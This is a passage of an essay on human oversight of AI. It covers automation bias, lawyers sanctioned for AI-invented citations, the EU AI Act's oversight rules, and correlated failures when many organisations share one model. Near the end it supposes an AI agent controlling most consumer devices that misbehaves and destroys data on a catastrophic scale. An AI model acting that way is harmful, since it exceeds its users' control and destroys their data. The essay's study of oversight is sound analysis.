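They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They partly agree with those who want better explanations and logs, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface eliminates fatigue.

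Mitchell and colleagues' argument is less of a problem for the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, because a circuit breaker does not depend on a person staying alert or keeping their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also say that audits, planted errors and staff rotation can work even when a reviewer's judgement has declined. The two sides therefore agree on many measures, but Mitchell and colleagues are more doubtful that companies will adopt them unprompted. They complain that developers measure success by speed and accuracy and leave most of the oversight to users.

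### Lawyers and invented citations

If personal liability is enough to make people check AI output, lawyers should be checking it. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it says, and courts can fine or suspend lawyers who cite cases that an AI invented. An invented case is also easier to detect than most AI errors, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up the citation.

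But the cases have continued. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. More than half (1,264) date from 2026. In 933, somebody had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support, which takes longer to detect than an invented case.

Many of these people were not lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) notes that a US appeals court counted only 239 cases involving American lawyers in February 2026. The number is still rising quickly. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by 10 October.

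These figures come from a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which mostly covers cases where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It does not track every false citation or every use of AI in court, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors. If American lawyers had used AI for 100,000 filings in 2024 and five million in 2026, the rate would have fallen from 1.4 to about 0.7 decisions per 10,000 AI-assisted filings, even though the total number of decisions rose 26-fold. If they had used AI equally often in both years, the rate would also have risen 26-fold. Judges may also have become better at spotting invented cases, or more willing to write about them.

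The counts do show that the threat of sanctions has not stopped the problem, and that the burden on courts is growing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that courts have increased penalties after finding that lighter ones did not deter people. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that an Oregon lawyer had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs in early 2026. But a large penalty may not deter a lawyer who thinks detection is unlikely, or who doesn't know that the tool invents cases. Some of the lawyers said they did not have time to check.

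In one sense, oversight did move elsewhere, because an opponent, clerk or judge must have caught the errors in these cases. But Liu and colleagues note that courts consider these people badly placed to do the checking. It also takes up their time instead of the lawyer's. The database cannot show how many false citations everyone missed.

Evidence that lapses are rarer in large organisations would support the fourth position. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, while two had more than 1,000. Lawyers in the smaller firms often have nobody else to check their work. But Pfefferkorn also describes the profession as dominated by such firms, so we would need to know what share of filings they produce to tell whether they are overrepresented.

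A firm's own precautions can also fail. Markus Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a firm that had written rules on AI and trained over 200 of its staff. The lawyer who led its AI subcommittee learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately. Adding more lawyers doesn't guarantee a check either. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief, including a local lawyer who said he had received it at the last minute.

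Courts could check citations with software instead. The best agent that Liu and colleagues tested, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, found 84.4% of the false citations planted in legal texts. Its combined score for accuracy and completeness implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a person would still have to sort through many false alarms. Demir found that accepting one model's answer only when a second model agreed halved the number of wrong citations. Cases where the models disagreed went to a person.

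### A law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act tries to make organisations support the people who oversee high-risk AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limitations, detect anomalies, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

There is no evidence yet of how well this works, because the EU has postponed it. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products.

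Earlier experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias will achieve little on its own. Explaining the bias to Skitka's student participants made them follow wrong advice less often, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn users about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many cases each person has to review in an hour.

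Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, therefore overstates the problem in complaining that the Act says nothing about whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation they need. The complaint is fair about attention and motivation, though, because a competent person can still get bored.

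Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies may then do harm by making faulty systems seem legitimate. A government agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if the official nearly always agrees with the algorithm.

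Green does not rule out oversight, but would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. This is a demanding version of the fourth position, because the organisation has to show that its oversight works before it can use the system.

Rules that put a person in charge also affect who gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the company and its technology. The Tempe crash partly fits this description, because investigators mainly blamed the operator, and Uber had given her a job that people do badly. But she had also been looking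 at a phone, so some of the blame was fair.

The court made the lawyer in Brinsa's example pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm. That is harder to call a moral crumple zone, because the lawyer could have read the cases. But it shows that liability can fall on an individual instead of the organisation. In the example of the two competing companies, £3 million in damages kept them checking only because the companies had to pay. If courts make individual employees pay instead, the company still gains £2 million by cutting the checking.

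### What would test the claim about competition

Neither Lee nor Bengio and colleagues measure how often competition makes companies drop human review. If an AI developer delayed training a new model for safety reasons, that would show a company can sometimes slow down despite its rivals.

Such a delay would be weaker evidence about the warning by Bengio and colleagues that organisations *using* AI may stop paying people to verify its decisions. A chief executive can announce and defend the single, visible cost of a pause in training, whereas thousands of organisations would have to keep paying for verification on every decision, and hardly anyone outside would notice if they stopped. A better test would be to follow similar companies for several years and check whether those that kept human review lost business to those that cut it.

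### One model, many users

Even if each organisation's oversight is reasonably good, many organisations may depend on the same AI system. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a system that has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in any year. If the systems are unrelated, about ten companies will have a fault each year, and it is very unlikely that more than 30 will. If all 1,000 companies use the same system, most years will have no fault, but about once in a hundred years they will all have one at the same time. The average is ten companies a year in both cases, but suppliers and regulators may be able to cope with ten failures but not a thousand.

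Small lapses in checking then add up. If each of 1,000 companies has a 30% chance of catching the fault before it does harm, about 700 will be harmed in the same year.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how an update can change the error rate for everybody. They gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The best model from mid-2024 invented or misidentified 1.23% of the cases it cited, compared with 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, the chance that a document with 20 citations contains at least one such error rises from 22% to 74%. The tasks resembled filings that had already got people into trouble, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. But lawyers who had sensibly relaxed their checking in 2024 would all have needed to tighten it again at about the same time and for the same reason.

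A shared system also has an advantage, because one user's discovery can protect everyone else. If each of the 1,000 companies had only a 1% chance of noticing a fault, and their chances were independent, at least one would almost certainly notice it (a 99.996% chance). That company could tell the developer, which could fix the system for all of them. With 1,000 unrelated systems, each company would have to find its own fault.

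This advantage is smaller if the companies tend to miss the same things. They have all seen the same good record and may have dropped the same checks. They may also use the same automated checker, and running a thousand copies of it provides little more protection than running one.

Early discovery also helps only if the developer can act before the harm spreads. If a fault corrupts a few records a day, the first report may reach the developer in time to protect most users. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a worse case, in which a single AI agent controls almost every consumer device and its misbehaviour destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Market forces might eventually put the company out of business, but that would not restore the data. They therefore see concentrating so much power in one system as the bigger problem, and favour policies that keep control spread among many organisations.
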